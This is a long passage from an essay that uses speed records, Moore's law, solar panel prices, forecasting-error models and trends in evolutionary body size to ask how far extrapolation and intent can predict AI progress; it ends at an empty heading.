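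Before the flight, NASA's plans had pointed to a new record, but the agency put a safe landing first. According to Felton, in *Artemis II Was Expected To Break Several Records, But Afterwards?*, it chose a gentler path into the atmosphere to spare a heat shield that had caused trouble on the previous mission. *Artemis II in pictures* (Cutmore, 2026) reports that the next Artemis flight, due in mid-2027, will stay in low Earth orbit, and that a Moon landing will come in 2028 at the earliest. The 1969 record will therefore probably last at least 59 years.

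The two crews reached nearly the same speed because they made nearly the same journey. Anything that falls to Earth from the distance of the moon arrives at roughly 40,000 km/h, whatever rocket launched it. The human speed record therefore reflects how far from Earth people have been when they turned back. A crew returning from Mars would probably break it without a new kind of engine.

Uncrewed spacecraft have gone much faster. Felton reports that the Parker Solar Probe reached about 690,000 km/h in 2024, more than the hyperbola gives for 1981. But the probe gained most of its speed by falling towards the Sun, after repeated passes by Venus had shifted its orbit inwards. Its speed is also relative to the Sun, and Earth itself moves around the Sun at about 107,000 km/h. Adding the probe to Stine's graph would change both how the speed is produced and what it is measured against.

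### A chain of S-curves

Stine knew that no single kind of vehicle followed his curve. Each kind got faster quickly and then levelled off near a practical limit, and the combined line kept rising only because new kinds were invented. Broderick thought the combined line was meaningless because it joined four or five separate histories. That seems too harsh, since a chain of inventions is a real pattern if the same incentives keep producing them. But however many points Stine plotted, they covered only about six kinds of travel (feet, horses, ships, trains, aircraft and rockets), which is thin evidence that a seventh would arrive when the curve predicted.

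The official airspeed record is a shorter chain of the same sort. Propeller aircraft raised it from 41 km/h in 1906 to 755 km/h in April 1939. Progress then slowed because the tip of a propeller blade moves faster than the aircraft and reaches the speed of sound first, creating shock waves that waste the engine's power. By 2017 the best piston-engined aircraft had reached 855 km/h, a gain of 100 km/h in 78 years.

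Jet engines need no propeller, and they took the record to 976 km/h in November 1945. It passed 1,800 km/h in 1956, 2,400 in 1959 and 3,300 in 1965. In July 1976 an American spy plane, the Lockheed SR-71, flew at 3,529.6 km/h, and it still holds the record 50 years later.

Astral Codex Ten attributes the plateau to ramjets reaching their limit at about 3,500 km/h and to a lack of economic or regulatory will to develop anything better. The second reason is stronger. A ramjet has no compressor and uses the aircraft's speed to compress incoming air. The SR-71's jet engines worked partly this way at top speed, and heat limited them. When a fast aircraft brings air to a stop, the air's temperature rises with the square of the speed, and at 3.3 times the speed of sound it passes 400 °C before any fuel burns.

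Aircraft with other engines had already flown much faster than that. The X-15, a rocket plane, carried a pilot at 7,274 km/h in 1967, though it did not qualify for the official record because a bomber had lifted it into the air. In 2004 an uncrewed NASA aircraft with a more advanced relative of the ramjet reached 10,870 km/h. The technology for higher speeds existed, but nobody turned it into an aircraft for everyday use.

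### The price of going faster

The causes of the plateau mostly combine physical limits with lack of will, because physics determines how hard it is to go faster and people decide whether to make the effort. The speed of light is an absolute limit, but no vehicle has come close to it.

For rockets, the price rises brutally. A rocket must carry its fuel, and then more fuel to push that fuel. Ignoring gravity and air resistance, the rule is

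launch mass / final mass = e^(speed gained / exhaust speed)

The best chemical engines have an exhaust speed of about 16,000 km/h. At that exhaust speed, a rocket needs a launch mass nearly six times its final mass to gain 28,000 km/h. To gain 588,000 km/h, it would need about nine million billion tonnes at launch for every tonne that arrived. The limit comes from the energy in chemical bonds, as it did for gunpowder, and a different source of energy would raise it. In the 1960s, American engineers ran test-stand trials of nuclear rocket engines that had roughly twice the exhaust speed of chemical ones. The government ended that work in 1973.

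Concorde worked technically but failed commercially. The British and French governments agreed in 1962 to build a supersonic airliner, and it carried passengers from 1976 to 2003 at more than twice the speed of its competitors. In February 1996 one crossed from New York to London in under three hours. But it burned far more fuel per passenger than a jumbo jet, and the United States and other countries banned supersonic airliners over land because of their sonic boom, which left only a few ocean routes. Only British Airways and Air France flew it regularly, with 14 aircraft between them. After a fatal crash in 2000 and a slump in air travel, both airlines retired it, and the top speed available to airline passengers fell by more than half.

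Military aircraft slowed down as well. The F-35, a fighter now in production, reaches about 1.6 times the speed of sound, which is slower than the American fighter that took the speed record in 1958. Missiles had made speed a weaker defence, and air forces preferred to spend on stealth and sensors.

Apollo ended for similar reasons. At its height in the mid-1960s, NASA took more than 4% of US federal spending, mainly to land Americans on the moon before the Soviet Union got there. Once they had landed, there was much less reason to pay. NASA cancelled three planned landings in 1970, leaving some Saturn V rockets unused, and the last crew left the moon in December 1972.

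The Technium's *Plateau of Progress* discusses a chart by George Whitesides, then head of the space tourism company Virgin Galactic, that shows two centuries of rising vehicle speed followed by a plateau. Whitesides noted that if tenfold increases resumed, vehicles would reach the speed of light by 2060. Kevin Kelly, who writes the site, bet against it. He observed that most technologies with long records of doubling handle information, while those that depend on energy, such as transport, seldom keep up that pace. This modestly supports AI forecasters, because doubling a vehicle's speed takes at least four times the energy, and no comparable law ties a computer's usefulness to its power supply. However, AI still needs a great deal of electricity, which requires continued funding.

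### Who had to want the moon

The first form of the objection from intent is that nobody reaches a distant level of capability without aiming at it. The moon landing looks like the best example, since nobody lands on the moon by accident.

Most of the rise in speed, however, needed no such aim. Railway companies wanted to carry passengers sooner, and air forces wanted to outrun one another. Germany fired the first large rocket, the V-2, at London and other cities. The Soviet rocket that launched Sputnik was built to carry a hydrogen bomb to the United States, and with an extra stage it put Gagarin into orbit. A missile that can hit another continent travels at about 25,000 km/h, close to the 28,000 km/h needed for orbit, so governments that wanted only missiles still built rockets almost fast enough to reach orbit.

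Some of the engineers wanted more than that. Wernher von Braun, who led the V-2's development, and Sergei Korolev, his Soviet counterpart, had both dreamed of space travel since their youth, and they used military money to pursue it. The makers therefore had at least two purposes, and the funders didn't need to share the engineers' goal.

Even the military purpose was intermittent. Air Force/Space Digest's *Dawn of the Missile Age* describes how US military budgets collapsed after 1945, when little was done about missiles. In March 1948 a panel of civilian scientists told the Defense Department that an Earth satellite was clearly feasible, but advised postponing it because neither the Navy nor the Air Force had found a use that justified the cost. Stine says the officers who drew the speed curve in 1953 did so to convince people that space flight was coming and that the Air Force should act.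 Such a forecast can help bring about what it predicts, but this one can't have done much to bring about Sputnik, since the officers weren't trying to persuade the Soviet engineers who met the deadline.

The landing was different because it required a great deal of equipment and planning that had no other purpose. In May 1961, the month of Stine's essay, President Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to putting a man on the moon before the end of the decade. After that, engineers had to design a lander with legs, a suit for walking in a vacuum, and a way for two spacecraft to meet in orbit around the moon, none of which a missile needs. None of this work appears on a graph of speed, which rises by only about 40% from Gagarin to Apollo 10.

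The critics are right that somebody had to intend the moon landing, but wrong to say the same of the speed that made it possible. A president, a Congress willing to pay and eventually hundreds of thousands of workers had to pursue the last stretch deliberately for about eight years, but this required no intent in the rockets themselves.

In January 1960, 16 months before Kennedy announced the goal of a moon landing, *Look* published a new timetable in which its experts correctly predicted that the first man would reach the moon between 1967 and 1969. Two years earlier, the magazine's experts had predicted the 1990s. Sputnik had shown that large rockets worked and had started a race, and people who understand a rivalry can sometimes predict which goals the rivals will adopt. They were less good at foreseeing that the rivals would lose interest. AI developers have already announced a comparable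 goal, so on this evidence a critic would do better to ask how long investors will pay for it than whether anyone intends it.

### The monkey and the rocket

A forecaster can also be wrong about what counts as progress. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a logician and early machine translation researcher, coined the term *first-step fallacy* for the belief that an early success in AI is a step toward the final goal. Calling a success a first step assumes that the goal can be reached and that this path leads to it.

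He took an example from his own field. A child is looking for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." Human readers can tell that the pen is a playpen because they know a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen, but a program with only a dictionary and a grammar lacks that information. Asia Times (2020) quotes his complaint that researchers who held out for fully automatic translation had misled themselves and their sponsors, when they already knew how to build useful systems that did part of the work.

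The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus took up the term and described the fallacy as the claim that researchers had been "inching along a continuum" towards AI since their earliest programs, so that even trivial improvements counted as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, first made the joke that a monkey climbing a tree was getting closer to landing on the moon. Hubert Dreyfus thought this kind of progress stopped at common sense, the everyday knowledge that nobody had managed to write down as rules.

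*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) applied the argument to newer systems. People had called Deep Blue the first step of an AI revolution, IBM had said much the same of its question-answering system Watson, and a headline had called OpenAI's text generator GPT-3 a step towards general intelligence. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thought such descriptions mistook success in a narrow area for progress along a single scale. Deep learning systems often failed when a situation differed from their training data, and they could rarely apply what they had learned to a new task. She expected the field's cycle of enthusiasm and disappointment to continue.

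She was right about Deep Blue, which could only play chess. GPT-3 was a weaker example, because one model could already translate, answer questions and write simple programs without separate training for each. *Review of "Why AI is Harder Than We Think"* makes this reply while accepting that the fallacy is real. It offers guesses of 0.001% of general intelligence for a chess program and 1% for GPT-3, which would put GPT-3 closer to 100% than to the chess program when measured in factors of ten. The numbers are invented, and the argument assumes the single scale that Mitchell disputes. The better evidence is that the same general method later produced systems that write software and solve research-level mathematics. These systems also interpret Bar-Hillel's sentence correctly, though nobody programmed in the sizes of boxes and pens.

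Bergstrom and West, in *The First-Step Fallacy*, applied the argument to language models. They mocked the attitude that these models "can't do math yet" but would only get better, and they expected serious trouble soon as developers ran out of human-written text. By September 2026, AI had scored 94% on the FrontierMath problems. Bergstrom and West define the fallacy as the belief that rapid progress in the recent past makes greater progress inevitable. That belief is a mistake, as Stine's curve shows, but the Dreyfus brothers had a different mistake in mind. Stine was on a real path to the moon and misjudged how far it went, whereas the monkey in the Dreyfus brothers' example was never on such a path.

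Height alone doesn't distinguish a monkey climbing a tree from an early rocket. Robert Goddard's first liquid-fuelled rocket, launched in March 1926, rose only 12.5 metres, which is lower than many monkeys had climbed. But it carried its own oxygen and didn't need anything to hold on to, so the same method could keep working with more fuel and more stages, all the way to the moon. For work done on a computer, language models now look much more like Goddard's rocket than like the monkey. The case is less clear for physical work. Mitchell's paper opens with the companies that had promised self-driving cars by 2020. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several cities, but they came years late and most cars still need a driver.

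## Computer chips and solar panels: steady improvement without an agreed end point

Vehicles stopped getting faster when nobody would pay for the next increase in speed. Buyers have kept paying for the next improvement in computer chips and solar panels for more than 60 years, although nobody decided in advance how far the improvement should go. Chip companies planned much of their progress together, while solar companies mostly competed for whatever buyers they could find.

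### A forecast that became a schedule

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, published a forecast based on a graph with five points. *Establishing Moore's Law* (Mollick, 2006) explains that the forecast was about cost. Putting more components on a chip spreads the price of the silicon over more of them, but it also raises the chance that a flaw ruins the whole chip, so in any year there is a number of components per chip that makes the cost per component lowest. That number had been doubling every year, and Moore saw no reason for this to change for at least ten years. At that rate, it would rise from about 64 in 1965 to 65,000 in 1975.

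The forecast proved fairly accurate, but in 1975 Moore slowed it to a doubling every two years, and business journals often give 18 months. Over ten years, doubling every year multiplies a number by 1,024, while doubling every two years multiplies it by 32. Mollick argues that "Moore's law" looks so accurate partly because it is several laws that replaced one another as the industry changed. Moore predicted the new rate correctly, but his reason for the slowdown was partly wrong. He expected a new kind of memory chip to use up the gains from clever design by about 1980. The new chips failed because natural background radiation disrupted them, and the slowdown came almost at once.

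The two-year version has held up well since. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 transistors in 1971, and Nvidia's Blackwell processor had 208 billion in 2024, which is one doubling every two years for 53 years. Nvidia reached that number by joining two chips together, so the result depends a little on what counts as a chip.

Keeping to such a pace takes planning. A chip factory relies on machines and materials from many companies, and a change to one step usually requires changes to others. A company that makes lenses for printing circuits has to know years ahead how fine the lines will be. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?*, the historian Cyrus Mody explains that these companies needed a common target because they couldn't see everything the others were doing. Moore's law gave them that target, and in the 1990s the industry wrote it into shared roadmaps, which became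 the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors. The roadmap listed what each part of the process would have to achieve in each of the next 15 years or so, and marked in red the requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet.

Mody says that even the heads of chip companies feel they have little choice but to keep to the schedule, because each believes that rivals and suppliers will. Another historian, David Brock, compares Moore's law to an act of Congress that the industry's leading institutions passed because it was useful to them. Kevin Kelly, by contrast, thinks the pace comes from the materials, and that people can do little to speed it up and perhaps not much to slow it down.

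A general argument by the sociologist Donald MacKenzie supports Brock's side. He held that a pattern of technical change lasts partly because people believe it will last. If engineers expect chips to double in capacity, they design products that need the extra capacity, investors pay for the factories, and a company that doubts the trend loses customers to one that doesn't. According to *Machines and Us*, Christianity Today's review of his book *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie found that the laser gyroscope, an aircraft navigation instrument, came to dominate largely through a self-fulfilling prophecy and not because it was better than its competitors. Moore called his own law "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", as quoted in Bits&Chips' *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*.

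This is plausible, and the people closest to the industry believe it, but it is hard to test because there is no comparable chip industry that developed without Moore's law. Demand for cheap computing grew so fast that it might have paid for similar progress anyway. Belief also isn't always enough to sustain a trend. Chip companies, including Intel, had also expected the clock speed of processors, the number of steps they take per second, to keep rising. Intel's Pentium 4 went from 1.5 billion steps per second in 2000 to 3.8 billion in 2004. Intel then cancelled a planned 4 billion version because faster chips ran too hot. Clock speeds have risen only slowly since, although the trend described by Moore's law continued.

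### Many buyers with different reasons

Solar panels had no equivalent of the chip roadmap for most of their history. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, put the price of one watt of solar capacity at $256 in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars. By 2013 it had fallen by a factor of about 2,330, to 82 cents. Over a much longer period, the price of coal went up and down without any lasting trend.

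The people who bought, subsidised and made solar panels didn't need to agree on what a panel should cost in 2026. Solar cells were first put to practical use in 1958, on the satellite Vanguard I. Satellite engineers wanted a light power supply that didn't run out, and price hardly mattered to them. Later buyers included the owners of remote radio masts and the makers of pocket calculators. In 2000 Germany guaranteed anyone who installed panels a high price for their electricity for 20 years, and Chinese companies built factories largely to supply subsidised foreign markets like this one.

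Some governments and investors did have a larger aim. In *Technocalvinism*, technology entrepreneur Luke Drago points out that they paid for renewable energy before it could compete because they wanted a substitute for fossil fuels. The US Department of Energy also set price targets. Without subsidies, the solar trend would probably have been much slower. But most of this money bought more panels at the current price.

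Physical limits left plenty of room for the price of solar panels to fall. The first practical silicon cell, in 1954, turned about 6% of sunlight into electricity, and an ordinary panel today turns a little over 20%. Since efficiency rose less than fourfold, most of the fall in price came from making panels more cheaply. Efficiency cannot exceed 100%, but the limit on cheaper manufacturing is much further away.

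A regularity first noticed in aircraft factories describes this kind of progress. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright reported that the cost of an aeroplane fell by a fixed percentage each time the total number ever built doubled. *Wright's law* generalises this to other products:

cost = *a* × (cumulative output)^ω

Here *a* is the cost of the first unit, and ω is a negative number that sets how fast costs fall. Solar panel costs fall roughly 20% with each doubling of cumulative output, which makes ω about −0.32. A panel that costs $100 will cost $80 after one doubling, $64 after two and $51 after three. Each doubling takes as many new panels as everyone has made before, so costs fall steadily from year to year only if output grows exponentially. If cumulative output doubles every three years, costs fall about 7% a year.

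Wright's law also applies to rockets. They have hardly become faster since 1969, but they have become cheaper, so a forecaster who tracked only their speed would have missed the improvement. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a 2026 paper, finds that launch costs follow the law almost perfectly. If the amount of cargo sent to orbit keeps growing at 13.3% a year, as it did between 2010 and 2025, the average cost per kilogram should fall from about $3,800 now to $1,600 at the end of the decade and $300 in 2040.

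### How well the trends predicted

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013) is the largest early backtest of such laws. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues collected between 10 and 39 years of costs and output for each of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. For each past year, they fitted six formulas to the data up to that point and forecast the cost in every later year on record. The formulas included Wright's law, a general form of Moore's law in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year whatever the output, and a formula that tied cost to annual output. The rest were variations or combinations of these. One combination, of time and cumulative output, fitted the past well but forecast so badly that they dropped it.

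Wright's law gave the most accurate forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The two hardly differed because cumulative output had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, and under exponential growth a fixed percentage fall in cost per doubling of output is also a fixed percentage fall per year. Accuracy depended far more on the technology being forecast than on the formula. The test also favored Wright's law somewhat because it used actual output from later years, which a real forecaster would have to predict.

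Farmer and Lafond wanted to know how wrong such forecasts usually are. They treated cost as a *random walk with drift*, which moves by the same average amount each year plus a random shock:

*y*(*t*) = *y*(*t* − 1) + μ + *n*(*t*)

In this formula, *y*(*t*) is the natural logarithm of the cost in year *t*. The drift, μ, is the average yearly change in that logarithm, so a drift of −0.10 means that costs fall by about 10% a year. The shock in year *t* is *n*(*t*), which averages zero and has a standard deviation of *K*. Shocks are permanent in this model, so after a bad year the forecast starts from the new, higher cost.

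Their estimates for five technologies show how much the numbers vary.

| Technology | Drift (μ) | Change in cost per year | Size of shocks (*K*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | −0.50 | −39% | 0.24 |
| Computer memory (DRAM) | −0.45 | −36% | 0.38 |
| Solar panels | −0.10 | −10% | 0.15 |
| Milk (US) | −0.02 | −2% | 0.02 |
| Nuclear electricity (US) | +0.13 | +14% | 0.22 |

Across their technologies, the faster costs fell, the larger the shocks tended to be.

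Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, give the variance of the forecast error in the simplest case:

variance = *K*²(τ + τ²/*m*)

Here τ is the number of years ahead and *m* is the number of past yearly changes the forecaster used to estimate the drift. The first term, *K*²τ, comes from future shocks, which accumulate each year. The second comes from error in the estimated drift. An average of *m* noisy changes has a variance of *K*²/*m*. This error repeats every year, so the total grows in proportion to τ and its variance in proportion to τ².

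With a drift of −0.10, *K* = 0.15 and *m* = 33, the logarithm of the price of solar panels should fall by 10 × 0.10 = 1 over ten years, so the median forecast is e⁻¹, or 37% of today's price. The variance is 0.15² × (10 + 100/33), or about 0.293, which gives a standard deviation of 0.54. The price should have roughly a two-in-three chance of ending up within one standard deviation of the median, between e^(−1.54) and e^(−0.46), or about 21% to 63% of today's price. There is also about a 3% chance that panels will cost more than they do today.

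The uncertainty of a forecast depends heavily on the length of the record. Most measures of AI have records closer to 7 yearly changes than to 33. With only 7, more than half the variance of a ten-year forecast would come from uncertainty about the drift.

In the backtest, Farmer and Lafond used only the latest five yearly changes each time, which let them make 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. The main reason seems to be that shocks come in runs, so a good year tends to follow a good year. A version of the model that allows for this matched the errors well. With their settings, the ten-year range for solar panels widens to about 18% to 76%.

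They also found that forecasts improved as they used more past changes, up to 16. Older data would not have helped much if technologies often changed course.

However, the results look better because the researchers dropped 13 of their original 66 technologies whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity and crude oil. They judged this from the complete record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. The backtest of the remaining 53 is therefore good evidence about technologies that improve over the whole period, but weaker evidence about whether a technology that is improving now will keep improving.

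### The forecasts that kept levelling off

In edition after edition of its annual *World Energy Outlook*, the International Energy Agency projected that yearly additions of solar capacity would level off or fall slightly. Additions kept growing, so each new projection started from a higher point. The world installed roughly 100 gigawatts of solar panels in 2017 and roughly 600 in 2024. Astral Codex Ten, using a chart by the researcher Auke Hoekstra, ranks the agency's solar forecasts second in a "hall of fame" of people who predicted a plateau too soon.

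In the agency's defence, its main projections were scenarios that assumed governments would carry out the policies they had announced and adopt no new ones. Much of the early demand came from subsidies with an end date, so a plateau was a reasonable result of that assumption. But governments kept adopting new policies, and each fall in price brought in buyers who needed less subsidy or none. A model with fixed policies leaves out much of this feedback between rising sales and falling prices.

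Growth was also less smooth than Alexander suggests. Installations hardly rose in 2012 or 2018, and in either year a sensible person might have thought they had plateaued. Even trend extrapolation overestimated prices. A fall of 10% a year from 82 cents a watt in 2013 gives about 27 cents in 2024, but by then large buyers on the world market were paying about 10 cents.

### Who has to want the end point?

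Solar panels are a difficult case for the objection from intent. The engineers who put six small cells on Vanguard I were not trying to make solar electricity cheap enough for suburban homes in Germany. Their purchase helped keep a small industry going, and later buyers did the same for their own reasons. The chip industry looks more deliberate, but its roadmap covered only about 15 years at a time, and each edition added further years at the end. An engineer in 1971 only had to want the next chip to hold more transistors than the last, without aiming for an eventual 208 billion.

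Makers and buyers need a purpose, but it can be as modest as wanting the next step at a price they are willing to pay. Only a goal like the moon landing, which needed its own special equipment, requires people who want the end point itself. A trend is much more likely to continue when each step is useful to many buyers. Almost everybody who buys electricity benefits from a slightly cheaper panel, and most people who buy computers benefit from a chip with twice the transistors. A slightly faster successor to Concorde would have been useful to few people, and no airline ordered one. For AI, much therefore depends on whether each slightly more capable system finds buyers who cover the cost of building it.

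### Could the makers stop?

Chip and solar companies never tried to stop their own trends, so neither case shows whether they could have. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, who founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, think the choice to stop such a trend is mostly an illusion. In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), they compare humanity to a stream flowing down into a valley, and say that barriers only delay it.

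Barnett and colleagues' main evidence is that inventions tend to appear soon after they become possible, often in several places at once. Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium in 1886. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in 1876. The Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigation, currency and professional armies after more than 10,000 years apart. Barnett and colleagues conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution, and that people will find it whatever they think of the consequences.

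Drago replies that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never on carts. Even where everyone adopts a technology, the design can depend on who has influence. Household refrigerators could have run on gas, and MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* attributes their electric motors to the electricity industry's influence over buyers. A bigger difficulty is that simultaneous invention shows only that a first version will appear, not that people will keep improving it. The Soviet Union flew a supersonic airliner two months before Concorde's first flight, and neither aircraft had a successor.

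Grace had already argued against inevitability in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She listed valuable technologies that people had slowed or avoided over safety or ethical concerns. They include nuclear power, genetically modified food, geoengineering (deliberate changes to the climate) and human cloning. US regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A bacteria from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Technologies can also be delayed without such concerns. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace guesses that economic forces are "feebler than commonly thought".

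Barnett and colleagues answer some of these. Countries could restrict nuclear power because coal and gas were nearly as good, whereas nuclear weapons had no substitute and several countries built them. Cloning would take decades to give a country any advantage, and it has been possible for only about one generation. Their rule is that nobody can hold back a technology that offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages. Drago complains that nothing could refute this, because they can say of any technology people gave up that its advantages weren't overwhelming enough. That is fair unless they say beforehand which technologies qualify. They do say that AI qualifies, so at least their claim about AI could be refuted.

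He is less convincing when he says that people who believed in inevitability would not bother to recruit. The essay does end with a job advertisement, which is a reason to read it with care. But a trend can be predictable because people reliably work to sustain it. The chip executives Mody describes worked hard to keep up a trend that each of them felt powerless to change.

Much of the dispute is about how long a delay has to be before it counts as stopping a technology. Barnett and colleagues accept that rules can delay a technology, and most of Grace's examples are delays or restrictions in some countries. The difference between delaying a technology and stopping it is small for a forecaster. Anyone who predicted a strep A vaccine for 1990 by extending earlier progress was wrong, even if a vaccine eventually arrives.

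Restrictions can also change the trend itself. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* reports that nuclear plants at first became cheaper as companies built more of them, as Wright's law predicts. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition raised costs directly and reduced the number of plants built, so builders had fewer chances to learn how to make them cheaply. Nuclear power then lost orders to cheaper alternatives and the industry learned still less, the reverse of solar, where lower prices brought more orders and more learning.

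The evidence for restraint also has gaps. AI Impacts had studied only three cases in depth (nuclear power, geoengineering and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines), and its list of *Incentivized technologies not pursued* marks about a dozen others as merely plausible. In those three cases, the benefits were often spread so widely that no single company or country could collect much of them. For example, an oil company that cooled the planet could not charge everyone who benefited. AI Impacts expects AI companies to profit more easily from what they build, which would make restraint harder.

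The number of people who have to cooperate also matters. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the finest circuits, and the Dutch government has kept them from Chinese buyers since 2019. The close coordination that kept Moore's law on schedule therefore lets governments interrupt it, at least for one country. AI developers depend on those chips, so their supply is easier to restrict than that of a solar company with many possible suppliers. But AI Impacts points out that a data centre training a dangerous model may look just like one updating a search engine. Also, halving the number of nuclear plants roughly halves the risk, whereas a single AI system might be enough to cause a global disaster.

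## Body size in evolution: a trend that nobody intended

People paid for each improvement in chips and solar panels because they wanted it, though nobody chose the end point. Animals also grew enormously over hundreds of millions of years, but nobody wanted any of the steps. In the nineteenth century, the American palaeontologist Edward Cope noticed that mammals had become much larger since the dinosaurs died out. *Cope's rule* is the claim that lineages tend to grow larger as they evolve. Cope thought animals had an inborn drive towards size. Biologists have long since abandoned that idea, so his rule is a good test of whether a trend can last without purpose.

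### Mammals and sea creatures

Alroy (1998), in *Cope's Rule and the Dynamics of Body Mass Evolution*, estimated the weights of 1,534 species of North American fossil mammals, mostly from the size of one molar. For each new species, he looked for a possible ancestor, an older species in the same genus (a group of closely related species), and found one for 779 of them. The newer species was larger in 442 of these pairs, or 56.7%, and newer species were 9.1% heavier on average. Without a bias toward larger size, about half of the newer species would have been larger.

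The two species in a pair first appeared an average of 2.6 million years apart, so a 9.1% increase per pair is about 3.4% per million years. The average size of mammals in the record grew by about 4% per million years, which is a doubling every 18 million years. Growth within lineages can therefore explain most of the overall trend.

Fossil collections contain too few small animals, whose bones are easily destroyed or missed. Lindholm and Close (2025), in *Persistent body size bias in the fossil record*, put the median weight of North American fossil species at about 1.2 kg, compared with 0.13 kg for today's species together with those that died out in the last ice ages. Alroy compared species within the same genus, which protects his result from some of this bias. But he also found almost no growth among small mammals, so 9.1% is probably too high for mammals as a whole.

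*Cope's Rule in the Evolution of Marine Animals* (Heim, Knope and colleagues, 2015) compares 17,208 genera from the past 542 million years. The average volume of a sea animal rose 150-fold and the largest volume more than 100,000-fold, while the smallest volume fell less than tenfold. Stanford News' *Animals tend to evolve toward larger sizes over time, Stanford study finds* (2015) compares the change in the average to a sea urchin growing from 5 cm to nearly 30 cm across. Volume rises with the cube of length, so a 150-fold rise in volume takes a 5.3-fold rise in length. The average volume doubled about every 75 million years, roughly a quarter of the pace of North American mammals.

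Many groups don't follow Cope's rule. According to *Cephalopod body size and macroecology through deep time*, the group that includes squid and octopuses grew larger, while the straight-shelled cephalopods shrank for most of their history. *Turtle body size evolution is determined by lineage‐specific specializations* finds no trend in turtles and describes such trends as rare among vertebrates, but *No evidence for Peto’s paradox in terrestrial vertebrates* reports evidence for Cope's rule in all four vertebrate classes it covers. The two papers may disagree partly because the turtle study tested for a steady trend in one direction, while the other tested whether large species had gone through bursts of faster change.

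### A wall on one side

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Full House* (1996) that an average can rise without anything pushing it up. Life began about as small and simple as a living thing can be, a lower limit that Gould called the left wall. Its descendants had almost no room to become simpler, so as they diversified, the most complex species became more complex, although most living things remained bacteria. Gould compared this to a drunkard who staggers at random between a wall and a gutter. He has no preference for the gutter, but he eventually falls into it because the wall stops him on the other side.

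McShea (1996), in *Metazoan Complexity and Evolution*, calls this a *passive trend*, in which increases and decreases are equally common within lineages but a boundary stops the group from spreading in one direction. In a *driven trend*, increases are more common than decreases within lineages.

A simple calculation shows how fast a passive trend moves. Imagine 10,000 lineages that all start at size zero. At each step, a coin flip moves each lineage up or down by one, except that a lineage at zero can only move up. Without the wall, the sizes after *n* steps would form a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of √*n*. The wall folds the lower half of that curve onto the upper half. The average distance from the centre of a bell curve is √(2/π) standard deviations, or about 0.8, so

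average size ≈ √(2*n*/π)

This gives an average size of about 8 after 100 steps and 16 after 400. The largest lineage would reach about 40 after 100 steps and 80 after 400. The minimum would stay at zero, with about 800 lineages there after 100 steps and about 400 after 400 steps.

If each lineage starts far from the wall and has a 56.7% chance of moving up at each step, the same odds as in Alroy's pairs, it gains an average of 0.567 − 0.433 = 0.134 per step. This is a random walk with drift, the model Farmer and Lafond used for technology prices.

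| Steps | Passive trend: average rise | Driven trend: average rise |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 13 |
| 400 | 16 | 54 |
| 1,600 | 32 | 214 |

After 100 steps, the two averages are close enough that a forecaster with a short record could easily confuse them. Extending the passive trend in a straight line from its first 100 steps would give an average of 32 after 400 steps, twice the correct figure.

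### Telling a push from a spread

The average alone can't show whether a trend is driven, so biologists also look at the minimum size in the group. If the minimum rises along with the average, something is probably pushing the whole group. A steady minimum is less informative because it fits either a passive trend or a weak push. McShea adds that a rising minimum means little if the group is losing members, because the smallest ones may have died out.

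Comparing ancestors with their descendants is more reliable. In lineages well above the minimum body size, a passive trend should produce as many decreases as increases, while a driven trend should produce more increases than decreases. Gregory (2008), in *Evolutionary Trends*, calls this the most powerful test, although researchers can seldom identify true ancestors and have to use likely ones, as Alroy did.

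Both kinds of trend can give the whole group a lopsided size distribution, with many small species and a long tail of large ones. Biologists can also look at subgroups far from the lower limit to help tell the two apart. A subgroup's distribution should be roughly symmetrical if the limit is the cause, but lopsided too if a bias toward larger size affects every lineage.

The mammals in Alroy's study pass the ancestor test even though their minimum size stayed steady. The tendency to evolve larger bodies was close to zero in small mammals and stronger in larger ones, so the minimum could stay the same while the rest of the range moved up.

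The sea animals are harder to classify. Heim, Knope and colleagues (2014), in *A Driven Trend Toward Larger Size in the Evolution of Marine Animals*, ran simulations with no bias, with no bias but a lower limit on size, and with a bias towards larger descendants. The biased version matched the fossils best. But the 2015 paper attributes most of the increase to classes of already large animals splitting into more genera than the others. This is neither a spread away from a lower limit nor a bias towards larger size in most lineages, because the average can rise without any genus changing size. For example, ten genera of size 1 and ten of size 100 have an average size of 50.5. If the large ones split until there are twenty of them, the average rises to 67.

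People can easily mistake one surviving line for a trend, as the history of horses shows. Gregory explains that horses stayed at about 10 to 50 kg from 55 million to 20 million years ago, after which some lines grew, some stayed the same and others shrank. Old museum displays instead show a steady increase in size from small ancestors to the modern horse. If a dwarf line such as *Nannippus* had been the only survivor, the family would hardly seem to have grown at all.

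### Forecasting without a purpose

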